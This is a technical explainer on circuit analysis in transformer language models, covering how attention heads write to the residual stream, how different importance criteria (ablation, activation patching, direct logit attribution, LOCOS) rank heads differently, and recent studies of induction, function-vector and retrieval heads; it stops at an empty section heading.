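# Defining and measuring the importance of attention heads in transformer circuit analysis

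## Attention heads, the residual stream and circuits

Circuit analysis is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. Researchers use it to identify the parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour and to describe how those parts work together. Many of these parts are attention heads, which copy information from one place in the text to another. Papers in the field routinely call a particular head "important", but the word can refer to several different measurements. To tell them apart, readers need to know something about what a head computes and where its output goes.

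### From prompt to next token

A decoder-only transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2, Llama and most other language models, takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), a study of the 2019 model GPT-2 small, uses the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model's tokeniser splits this prompt into fourteen tokens, one for each of the thirteen words and one for the comma. A good continuation is "Mary".

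The model first replaces each token with a vector from a learned table, the embedding matrix. GPT-2 adds a second learned vector that encodes the token's position. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 entries. Each position in the prompt then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and later layers change it only by adding to it.

The additions come from a stack of blocks, twelve of them in GPT-2 small. Each block holds an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, which is a small feed-forward network). A layer takes the current stream as its input, computes one new vector per position, and adds that vector to the stream. With $x_i^{(\ell)}$ for the stream at position $i$ after block $\ell$, and $H$ heads in each attention layer, the update is

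$$x_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_i^{(\ell,h)} + m_i^{(\ell)},$$

where $w_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the vector that head $h$ adds, its write, and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector that the MLP layer adds. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) uses the same form, with one term per head. All the heads of a layer take the same stream as input, so none of them can respond to another in the same layer. The MLP layer comes second and takes in what the heads have just added.

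An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 768 entries. Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information between positions, which is why Wang and colleagues focused mainly on them.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream without overwriting what is there, so a later layer can cancel an earlier vector only by adding something close to its negative. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and every layer passes information through it.

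After the last block, $L$, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z_i = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\!\left(x_i^{(L)}\right), \qquad p(t) = \frac{e^{z_i[t]}}{\sum_{t'} e^{z_i[t']}}.$$

The entries of $z_i$ are the logits, raw scores with no fixed scale, and the second formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same read-out. The logit of "Mary" is the dot product of the normalised stream with the row of $W_U$ for "Mary". The model predicts what follows the prompt using only the logits at the final position, the second "to".

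$\mathrm{LN}$ stands for layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. GPT-2 also normalises the stream at the input to every attention and MLP layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that every step except the division is fixed, so an analyst can fold it into the neighbouring weight matrices. The divisor depends on the whole vector, which complicates any attempt to read off one head's share of a logit.

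The residual stream at the final position of GPT-2 small is the sum of 157 vectors, ignoring constant bias terms: one embedding, 144 head outputs (twelve layers of twelve heads) and twelve MLP outputs. Most of circuit analysis relies on this sum.

### Inside one head

At each position $i$, an attention head computes how much to take from each position up to and including $i$, and what to take from it.

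The first is the attention pattern. The head multiplies the normalised stream $\tilde{x}_i$ at the position it writes to by a query matrix $W_Q$, and the normalised stream $\tilde{x}_j$ at each candidate source by a key matrix $W_K$. It then compares the results:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname*{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{(W_Q\tilde{x}_i)\cdot(W_K\tilde{x}_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one over the sources $j$. The restriction $j \le i$ keeps the head from using tokens after position $i$. The head dimension $d_{\text{head}}$ is 64 in GPT-2 small, and dividing the scores by its square root keeps them from growing large enough to saturate the softmax.

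For the second, a value matrix $W_V$ compresses each source vector from 768 entries to 64. The head averages these compressed vectors with the weights $A_{ij}$, and an output matrix $W_O$ expands the average back to 768 entries. The result is the write:

$$w_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V \tilde{x}_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,\left(W_O W_V\right)\tilde{x}_j.$$

Elhage and colleagues write this more compactly as $h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\cdot x$. The matrix $A$ mixes vectors across positions without otherwise transforming them, and $W_O W_V$ applies the same transformation to the vector at each position. They call $W_O W_V$ the OV matrix and $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, which determines the attention scores, the QK matrix. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, describe the QK matrix as capturing where information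 comes from and the OV matrix as capturing what the head moves. Everything a head moves passes through 64 numbers, so its writes all lie in a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream.

Suppose a head at the final "to" of the prompt puts 0.9 of its attention on "Mary" and spreads the other 0.1 over the remaining tokens. Its write is 0.9 times the OV matrix applied to the stream at "Mary", plus a small remainder. The effect of this write on the prediction depends on the OV matrix. If the matrix turns the "Mary" vector into one that lines up with the "Mary" row of $W_U$, the write raises the logit of "Mary". With a different OV matrix, a head with the same attention pattern might lower that logit, write something that only a later layer uses, or write almost nothing.

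A striking attention pattern is poor evidence that a head matters. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount that early transformer researchers took strong attention as a sign of causal importance, usually without stating the assumption. They write that criticism of this assumption pushed researchers towards intervening on heads directly.

It may not be obvious that an attention layer's output splits into separate writes at all. The textbook definition, which Kadem and Zheng also give, stacks the 64-entry averages of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies that by a single large output matrix. But one can cut the large matrix into blocks, one for each head. With $r^h$ for the average that head $h$ computes before its output projection, matrix multiplication gives

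$$\left[\,W_O^{1}\;\; W_O^{2}\;\cdots\; W_O^{H}\,\right]\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ r^{2}\\ \vdots\\ r^{H}\end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{h}\, r^{h}.$$

In GPT-2 small, the large matrix is 768 by 768, and cutting it yields twelve blocks of 768 by 64. Elhage and colleagues use this exact identity to treat heads as independent units that run in parallel and each add their own vector to the stream. Only the layer's constant bias term, if the model has one, belongs to no particular head.

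The split leaves out what happens to a write afterwards, which depends on the write's token position. A write at the final position stays in the sum until the unembedding, and every later layer takes it in as part of its input. A write at an earlier position, say at the second "John", never enters the final position's sum, so it can affect the prediction of the next token only if some later head carries its information forward. A head writes once at each position, which makes fourteen writes on a fourteen-token prompt, and these may have quite different effects. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a head at a given token position as the unit of their circuit.

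### Circuits

Every output stays in the stream, so a component can influence any later component, not just those in the next layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes how this turns the model into a graph, where the nodes are components and an edge connects two of them whenever the output of one can feed into the other. A circuit is a sparse part of this graph that is responsible for a given behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) writes the model as a graph $G = (N, E)$ of nodes and edges, and a circuit as a subgraph $C = (N_C, E_C)$ with $N_C \subseteq N$ and $E_C \subseteq E$.

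There is less agreement on what should count as a node. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) traces the term back to a 2020 article on image models by Olah and colleagues. Their nodes were features, which are meaningful directions in a network's internal space. Work on language models has mostly used whole attention heads and MLP layers. These are coarser than features, but researchers don't have to find them because the architecture already defines them. Other studies use individual MLP neurons.

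Analysts usually test whether a circuit is responsible for a behaviour by measuring its faithfulness. They ablate everything outside the circuit, replacing those outputs with values meant to carry no information about the current prompt, and check how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour.

Analysts cannot run that test on every candidate circuit and keep the smallest that passes, because there are too many candidates. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and so about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets of heads. The models that Li and Subramani study have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers. Analysts instead score each component or edge individually and build the circuit from the highest-scoring ones.

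In the common workflow that Rai and colleagues describe, a method scores every edge on every prompt in a dataset, averages the scores over the prompts, and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target level of faithfulness, generally 80% or more. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences, ranks heads and MLP layers and sets the target at 85%. It ranks by the absolute value of the score, so components that strongly lower the metric rank as high as those that strongly raise it. Li and Subramani take a fixed share of the top-scoring components on each prompt, from 1% to 30%, and then keep those that recur across a large enough fraction of the prompts. This rule could exclude a head that scores very high on only a few prompts, even if its average score is high enough for the common workflow to include it.

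Wang and colleagues worked more by hand, going backwards from the logits and looking at each step for the heads that most affected the parts they had already found. This method also requires a score for each head and a judgement about how high the score must be. Whatever the procedure, the score determines which heads enter the circuit, and therefore which heads the final explanation covers.

### The indirect object identification task

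The prompt about Mary and John belongs to a task that Wang and colleagues call indirect object identification, or IOI. Each prompt has an opening clause with two names and a main clause that repeats one of them. The repeated name is the subject (S, here "John"), and the other is the indirect object (IO, here "Mary"), which the model should output next. They picked the task because it occurs in real language use but can be solved with a short procedure: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

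The prompts come from fifteen sentence templates, filled with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a list of twenty common words. Every filler is a single token, so prompts from the same template line up position by position. The subject can be either the first or second name in the opening clause, so a model that always copied the first name would fail half of the time.

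To measure performance, Wang and colleagues mainly use the logit difference at the final position, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one:

$$\Delta = z[\text{IO}] - z[\text{S}] = \left(u_{\text{IO}} - u_{\text{S}}\right)\cdot \mathrm{LN}\!\left(x^{(L)}\right) = \log\frac{p(\text{IO})}{p(\text{S})},$$

where $u_{\text{IO}}$ and $u_{\text{S}}$ are the rows of $W_U$ for the two names. A positive value means that the model prefers the correct name. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a head whose write merely signals that a name should come next, cancels out. The intact GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on this measure over 100,000 prompts. For a single prompt, a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

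The task remains a standard test case. Rai and colleagues use it on GPT-2 small and on two models with seven and eight billion parameters. Yamagiwa and colleagues still rely on Wang and colleagues' classification of the heads in their circuit.

An analyst can study a single head on this prompt in three basic ways. To read the head's write, the analyst runs the model once, unaltered, and measures how far the vector that the head adds at the final position points along $u_{\text{IO}} - u_{\text{S}}$. To remove the head, the analyst runs the model with the head's output replaced by a value meant to carry no information about this prompt, and records how far the logit difference falls. To restore the head, the analyst runs the model on an altered prompt, such as one with different names, while setting the head's output back to its value on the original prompt, and records how much of the logit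 difference returns.

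## What the word "important" leaves open

Reading a head's write, removing the head and restoring it all produce numbers that a paper could report as the head's importance, and an analyst can do each of them in several ways. The sentence "head $h$ is important for task $T$" is neither true nor false until the analyst has settled at least these points:

- the output metric, such as one token's logit, a logit difference, a log-probability, a loss or the share of correct answers;
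- the prompts that stand for the task;
- the unit, which can be the whole head at every position, its write at one position, or only its attention pattern with the value vectors left as they were;
- the intervention, if there is one, and the value that replaces the head's output (zero, an average, or the output from another prompt);
- whether to count only the direct effect of the write on the output, or the total effect, which includes the response of later components;
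- the state of the other heads, which may all be intact or partly ablated already;
- the sign and the averaging, meaning whether a head that lowers the metric counts as important and how to combine scores from many prompts;
- the cut-off between important heads and the rest.

These choices make up an importance criterion. Two researchers can agree on every measurement of a model and still name different heads as important if their criteria differ.

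### Criteria in recent papers

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, trace attention heads back to the training examples that shaped them. They concentrate on induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise its logit. To check that such a head affects predictions, they build sequences of random tokens: a prefix, a pattern A B C, a gap, and then A B again. The correct continuation is C. The score of head $h$ is the drop in C's logit when they set the head's output to zero:

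$$\Delta_h = \ell_{\text{clean}}(C) - \ell_{h \leftarrow 0}(C).$$

This metric is a single raw logit. A head that raised every logit in the vocabulary by the same amount would get a positive score, although removing it would leave every probability unchanged.

Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, want to shrink a model by deleting weights that matter little for reasoning. Their score is the expected rise in cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct tokens, when they mask a head:

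$$\Delta(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f^{\text{mask}(h)}(x),\, y\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, y\big)\right].$$

The prompts are 384 to 768 problems from three benchmarks of school mathematics, commonsense reasoning and science. Sheth and colleagues split them into three or five subsets and take the median across subsets, because masking a head occasionally causes a very large loss on a few examples. The median keeps those examples from dominating the ranking, but it can hide a head that a minority of problems depend on. For example, if masking a head raises the loss by 0, 0 and 3 in three subsets, the mean rise is 1 and the median is 0.

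Pooling the benchmarks has a similar drawback, since one score cannot show which of the three depends on a head. When Sheth and colleagues used their scores to delete 20% of the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model's accuracy on the science questions was 70.8%, compared with 43.9% under Wanda, an older method that ranks weights by their size and the size of their inputs. On the mathematics problems Wanda did better, with 72.1% against 65.4%. The head scores only partly explain these results, because the method also deletes MLP weights, whose importance it estimates only roughly.

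*Induction Meets Biology*, a study of protein models, measures a head's importance by its effect on the log-probability of the correct amino acid at a hidden position in one copy of a repeated segment. For each sequence, it builds a counterfactual by replacing every amino acid in the other copy with a similar one. A head's score is a gradient estimate of how the log-probability changes when the head's output moves between its values on the two sequences. The replacement value is therefore neither zero nor an average, and scoring does not remove any head.

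The last two criteria also treat sign in opposite ways. Sheth and colleagues rescale their head scores to run from 1 to 10, then multiply the size of each weight by its head's rescaled score before choosing which weights to delete. A head that strongly hurts predictions scores near 1, so its weights are more likely to be deleted than weights of the same size in other heads. The absolute-value ranking in *Induction Meets Biology* would place such a head near the top.

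Even a cut-off that sounds precise can be ambiguous. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) selects the top 2% of heads in each layer by a copying score, and compares the damage from zeroing them with that from zeroing the same number of random heads. Other studies take the top 2% of the whole model. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, that is about twenty heads, which could all be in a few middle layers. Two per cent of a single layer is less than one head, so the per-layer number has to be rounded. Rounding up would select 32 heads, one from every layer, including layers where no head scores high.

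### Five heads and one prompt

An invented example shows how much the criterion can matter. It uses the prompt about Mary and John, and the metric is the centred logit of "Mary" (its logit minus the mean logit over the vocabulary). We assume that only five heads affect this metric and that the divisor in the final normalisation stays fixed, so the heads' contributions add up.

Head A adds nothing directly to the metric, but B uses its output. B adds 3, or 2 if A is missing. C adds nothing while B is active, and adds 2 if B's output is zero. D subtracts 1. E adds 1 to the centred logit of every name, on every prompt. With all five heads intact, the total is $0 + 3 + 0 - 1 + 1 = 3$.

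The metric in the last column of the table is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", assuming that heads A to D do not change the logit of "John".

| Head | Behaviour | Direct write to the centred logit | Loss in the centred logit when this head alone is set to zero | Direct write to the logit difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | Supplies B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Promotes "Mary" | 3 | 1 | 3 |
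| C | Replaces B if B is missing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Suppresses "Mary" | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| E | Promotes every name | 1 | 1 | 0 |

B is by far the most important head by direct writes, and A does not matter at all, but A, B and E tie when ranked by loss. B's loss is only 1 because C adds 2 when B is removed. Setting both B and C to zero lowers the total from 3 to 0, a loss of 3, although their separate losses add up to 1. C's own loss also depends on B, rising from 0 while B is intact to 2 once B is gone. Dividing the credit between the two heads is a further problem.

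E's contribution cancels out of the logit difference because its output helps the model prefer "Mary" to "the" but not to "John". The replacement value also matters for E. If the analyst replaced E's output with its average over many prompts, the loss would be 0 even for the centred logit, because E writes the same thing every time.

Suppose the analyst keeps every head that scores at least 1. On the centred logit, B and E qualify by direct write, while A, B and E qualify by loss. Using absolute values adds D to both lists. C never qualifies, although it is the reason removing B does so little damage.

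Real circuits contain heads like A. In ESM-3, one of the two protein models in *Induction Meets Biology*, 149 of the 1,152 heads entered the circuit consistently across repeated runs. Of these, 99 attend to positions at a fixed distance, 43 favour particular amino acids, and seven are induction heads. The estimated direct influence on the output averages 40.94 for the induction heads and 2.63 for the fixed-distance heads, on the study's own scale. An analyst who ranked heads by direct influence alone would have missed most of the largest group.

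*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) also describes interactions like the one between B and C. It treats the ability to use earlier text for prediction as a complicated function of which heads are ablated, rather than a sum of the heads' contributions. One explanation it considers is that an MLP layer uses two heads but works reasonably well with either one alone.

### Importance and role

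An importance score measures how much an output depends on a head. A claim about a head's role describes what the head contributes, such as copying a name or encoding the operation the prompt specifies. Researchers often infer roles from attention patterns, even though a striking pattern is poor evidence that a head matters at all.

The clearest cases are heads that attend mostly to the special token at the start of the text. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave each head a sink score, the average attention from all positions to the start token. They removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Removing a head with a high sink score left accuracy close to the intact model's. The effect of removing a head with a low score varied more, and some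 of these removals lowered accuracy.

Sok and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when the text contains nothing relevant to the head. The start token is a convenient place to put the unneeded attention. No token comes before it, so its vector is the same on every prompt, and a head that attends almost only to it writes nearly the same vector each time. But some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B have high sink scores, and removing heads there sometimes does lower accuracy.

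A negligible loss from removing one head is also weak evidence about the effect of removing many. When Sok and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B at a ratio of 25%, starting with the heads that had the highest sink scores, its MMLU accuracy fell from 65.3% to 52.4%. Some of the pruned heads may well have mattered individually, so interactions between heads need not explain the whole drop.

The result of this pruning also depends on the metric. Across eight multiple-choice tests, the pruned Llama model averaged 63.1%, compared with 57.2% after pruning with Wanda-SP, a variant of Wanda that removes whole components. But its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.71 to 20.55, compared with 10.75 for Wanda-SP. Which method removed the less important parts therefore depends on whether the model is meant to answer test questions or predict text.

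For induction heads, the attention pattern is a better guide. Chen and colleagues track these heads mainly with an attention score, and in their smallest model the ablation score $\Delta_h$ rose and fell with it over training. But this case favours the attention score, since they chose the head for its copying pattern and tested it on a copying task. In another experiment, they searched for training examples that help an induction head form, and found more effective ones by measuring the head's direct contribution to the correct logit than by measuring only its attention pattern.

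Ablation does not establish a head's role either. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied three instruction-tuned models of seven to eight billion parameters on short problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Quirke first looked for heads whose removal damaged performance on one family of problems more than on any other. Each head's score was the damage to the target family minus the largest damage to another family. A head whose removal damages all families equally therefore scores zero, however large the damage.

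Quirke then tested whether a simple classifier could read the type of problem from the heads' outputs, and whether restoring a head's original output on the same prompt repaired the damage. In the last and most demanding test, Quirke copied a head's output into a prompt that required a different operation, to see whether the model would perform the source prompt's operation instead.

The time problems in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show how the results can diverge. Setting five selected heads to zero lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for any other family. Restoring the top-ranked head at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired 6%. The head evidently carries something about the prompt that the model needs, but Quirke found no evidence that it encodes whether to add or subtract. Copying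 the head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but a control that copied the output from a prompt with the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338.

None of the eight heads and head sets that Quirke lists as repairable at the prompt positions passed the transfer test. This negative result is limited because the full test covered about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and problem family, with 25 problems in each family. The heads may also encode operations in a form that the test misses. In a check on Qwen, injecting a vector known to encode a task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Still, the large loss from removing the heads and the large repair from restoring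 them were not enough to identify what the heads contribute.

A head's label can also be narrower than its function. One head in layer 23 of the Qwen model accounts for most of the selected effect on arithmetic, but in further checks, removing it also damaged answers outside arithmetic. Calling it an arithmetic head would therefore be misleading, even though it is important for arithmetic under Quirke's criterion.

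### Which heads drive in-context learning

The choice of criterion has changed the explanation of how models learn a new task from examples in the prompt. Researchers had long credited this ability, known as in-context learning, to induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task the examples demonstrate. They used twelve models with 70 million to seven billion parameters.

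They selected induction heads by attention alone. The model receives 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and the score adds up the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that came after it in the first:

$$S_I(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} A_{50+i,\;i+1}.$$

Yin and Steinhardt average this over 1,000 random sequences and scale the result to between 0 and 1. The calculation doesn't use the model's predictions.

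They selected function vector heads by restoration. Each prompt contains ten worked examples of a task and a final question, and shuffling the answers to the examples produces a corrupted prompt $\tilde{p}$ that no longer demonstrates the task. The analyst runs the model on $\tilde{p}$, replaces the head's output with its average $\bar{h}$ over uncorrupted prompts, and records how far the model's output for the correct answer $y$ rises:

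$$S_{FV}(h) = f(\tilde{p} \mid h := \bar{h})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y].$$

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score had no heads in common in seven of the twelve models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. The scores are still related. In most models, the top function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on function vector score.

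Yin and Steinhardt then ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models, but removing induction heads still lowered it more than removing random heads. They suspected that the effect of removing induction heads came from heads that scored high on both measures, so they repeated the experiment and kept the top 2% of function vector heads when ablating induction heads. In models above one billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. When they kept the top induction heads instead, removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably.

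Part of this result follows from how they selected the heads. The function vector score already measures a head's effect on answers to few-shot prompts, so heads that score high on it should matter for few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt computed the score on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on different ones, which guards against selecting heads that suit only particular tasks. But they still chose one group by its effect on few-shot answers and the other by its attention to random tokens, which gives the first group an advantage. This objection applies less to the finding about induction heads. In the larger models, a strong induction pattern without a high function vector score did not indicate that few-shot accuracy depended on the head.

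Changing the metric reverses the ranking. Earlier work, including *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference between the effects narrowed as models grew.

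The measure can also improve when the model gets worse. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that ablating most of the other heads appears to increase in-context learning. The proposed explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from the earlier text. If an ablation damages that knowledge, the earlier text accounts for more of the successful predictions, and the in-context learning score goes up.

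Chen and colleagues use nearly the same measure and conclude that induction heads do underlie in-context learning. Working with models of 14 to 160 million parameters, they removed or repeated the training examples that most favoured induction heads, and the in-context learning score rose and fell with the strength of those heads. In the smallest models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, however, ablating induction heads changed the measure no more than ablating random heads did. Ablation removes chosen heads from a trained model, whereas changing the training data can affect every part of the model, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden factor could be driving both scores.

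## Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution (DLA) is a common way to measure how much a head's output adds to a logit, or to a logit difference, without passing through any later component.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

At the final position, the residual stream after the last block is

$$x^{(L)} = e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} w^{(\ell,h)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} m^{(\ell)} + b,$$

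where $e$ is the embedding, $w^{(\ell,h)}$ and $m^{(\ell)}$ are the writes of the heads and MLP layers, and $b$ collects the constant biases of the attention layers. Let $u$ be the unembedding direction of interest. For the logit of "Mary" this is $u_{\text{IO}}$, and for the logit difference it is $u_{\text{IO}} - u_{\text{S}}$. The final normalisation comes between the stream and $u$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma(x)} + \beta.$$

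Here $\bar{x}$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The analyst folds the scale and the subtraction of the mean into $u$: multiplying $u$ by $\gamma$ and subtracting the mean of the result gives a new direction $v$. With $\sigma$ for the divisor in the intact run, the logit or logit difference is

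$$z_u = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(v\cdot e + \sum_{\ell,h} v\cdot w^{(\ell,h)} + \sum_{\ell} v\cdot m^{(\ell)} + v\cdot b\right) + u\cdot\beta,$$

and the score of a single head is its term in this sum:

$$\mathrm{DLA}(\ell,h) = \frac{v\cdot w^{(\ell,h)}}{\sigma}.$$

The contributions of all the components and biases therefore add up to the logit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) states the same result as an exact identity for the margin between two labels, while *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes the reconstruction as approximate. The sum is exact if it includes the bias terms. However, a head's term only approximates how much the logit would fall without the head, because removing the head's output would also change $\sigma$.

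### What recommends the score

DLA scores every head from one forward pass, while activation patching needs at least one more pass for each head. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) reports that patching takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as the paper's own direct score. DLA also leaves the head in place, so the analyst does not have to choose a replacement for its output.

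The scores are additive, so the contribution of a group of heads is the sum of their individual contributions. Ablation losses are not additive. In the five-head example, removing B and C together caused a loss of 3, although their separate losses added up to 1.

Each score also has a sign, which distinguishes heads that write towards the answer from heads that write against it. Ignoring the sign can greatly increase the number of components that seem important. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and applied the decomposition to single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads. Over 115 predictions, a median of 53 of these units supplied 90% of the net contribution to the predicted token. With signs ignored, reaching 90% of the total took 23,971 units, because most of the positive and negative contributions cancel in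 the net figure.

Oskin also removed the sixteen highest-ranked units under each convention. With signed ranking, the logit of the predicted token fell by 5.1 times the average change in the other logits, compared with 2.9 times with ranking by absolute value. Ranking by absolute value includes units that oppose the prediction, and removing those can raise the predicted token's logit.

The score can be divided further. A head's write is a weighted sum over source positions, so its score is too:

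$$\mathrm{DLA}(h) = \sum_{j\le i} \frac{A_{ij}\; v\cdot\left(W_O W_V\,\tilde{x}_j\right)}{\sigma}.$$

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this split to compare how much the tokens in a system prompt and in a user's message contribute to the next token. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) instead divides each contribution by feature, for example to find which features raise the logit of "verify" relative to "assume". A source position can hold information from words other than its own. By the time a late head attends to "Mary", earlier heads may have moved information from other words into the stream there, and the split credits all of it to that position.

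### Finding retrieval heads by what they write

Gema and colleagues use the split by source position to find retrieval heads, which fetch information from a long context. The usual test hides a short statement, called the needle, in a long unrelated text and asks about it. Earlier detectors scored heads by their attention. The main baseline among them, by Wu and colleagues, credits a head when the token it attends to most lies in the needle and matches the token that the model generates.

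That rule works for answers the model can copy word for word. The questions in NoLiMa, a newer benchmark, require the model to understand the needle. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write in the direction of "Yuki", the name that answers the question, but this would not count toward its score under the rule. The top head scores 0.97 on the standard test and 0.03 on NoLiMa.

The alternative that Gema and colleagues propose, LOCOS (logit-contribution scoring), uses what the head writes. For the correct token $y$ at generation step $t$, source position $j$ contributes

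$$\phi_j = A_{tj}\; u_y\cdot\left(W_O W_V\,\tilde{x}_j\right).$$

If the needle $N$ has $n$ tokens and the head can attend to $T$ positions, the score at this step is

$$\sum_{j\in N}\phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{T-n}\sum_{j\notin N}\phi_j.$$

The second term is the average contribution from a span of ordinary context of the same length as the needle. LOCOS averages the difference over all steps at which the model produces a correct answer token.

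The subtraction makes LOCOS different from plain DLA. In an example with illustrative numbers, Gema and colleagues place a needle of twelve tokens in a context of 3,000. The needle contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and the other 2,988 positions contribute 58.3 in total, an average of 0.23 per twelve tokens. The head's LOCOS score is therefore 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47, whereas all its contributions sum to 63. Unlike plain DLA scores, LOCOS scores don't sum to the logit, but they measure how much a head's contribution depends on the needle.

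To test the ranking, Gema and colleagues ablated the top heads in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using 800 NoLiMa trials not used in the scoring. They replaced each head's query with an average one, so the head could no longer adapt its attention to the current token. They graded the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Heads ablated in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L |
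|---|---:|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Top 50 by attention, with the same needle–context contrast | 0.148 |
| Top 50 by token matching, scored on the standard needle test | 0.292 |
| Top 50 by token matching, scored on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Ablating up to 50 random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Factual recall and simple arithmetic stayed near their original levels after the LOCOS ablation, so the model had not simply broken down.

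The third row of the table shows that much of the improvement over token matching comes from the contrast between needle and context, which works even with attention weights alone. In two of the six models, the attention-only version did about as well as LOCOS. In Gemma-3-27B it did better. Ablating the 20 heads it ranked highest lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS's top 20.

The ablation test is also partly circular, since LOCOS selects heads that write towards the correct token and the test measures whether that token still appears. To address this, Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing strongly to the answer from outside the needle. ROUGE-L stayed near its original level. This control only partly answers the objection, because a head that reads the needle and writes *against* the answer also gets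 a negative score, and removing it should not hurt performance.

Most of the top LOCOS heads are not among the most important individually. Gema and colleagues also scored every head in two models by activation patching, restoring one head at a time on a prompt with the needle removed or scrambled. Two of the top ten LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also in the top ten by patching. Gema and colleagues recommend treating the top LOCOS heads as a group that the model needs collectively.

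They attribute the gap between a direct score and a head's causal contribution to the final normalisation, to later heads that amplify or cancel the head's output, and to later MLP layers that turn that output into something useful for the answer. A tuned lens, a linear correction trained separately for each layer, can account for the normalisation and the later heads but not the MLP layers. Applying a tuned lens to Gemma-3-27B brought two heads in layer 11 into the top group and left the concentration in late layers otherwise unchanged.

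### The cost of freezing the normalisation

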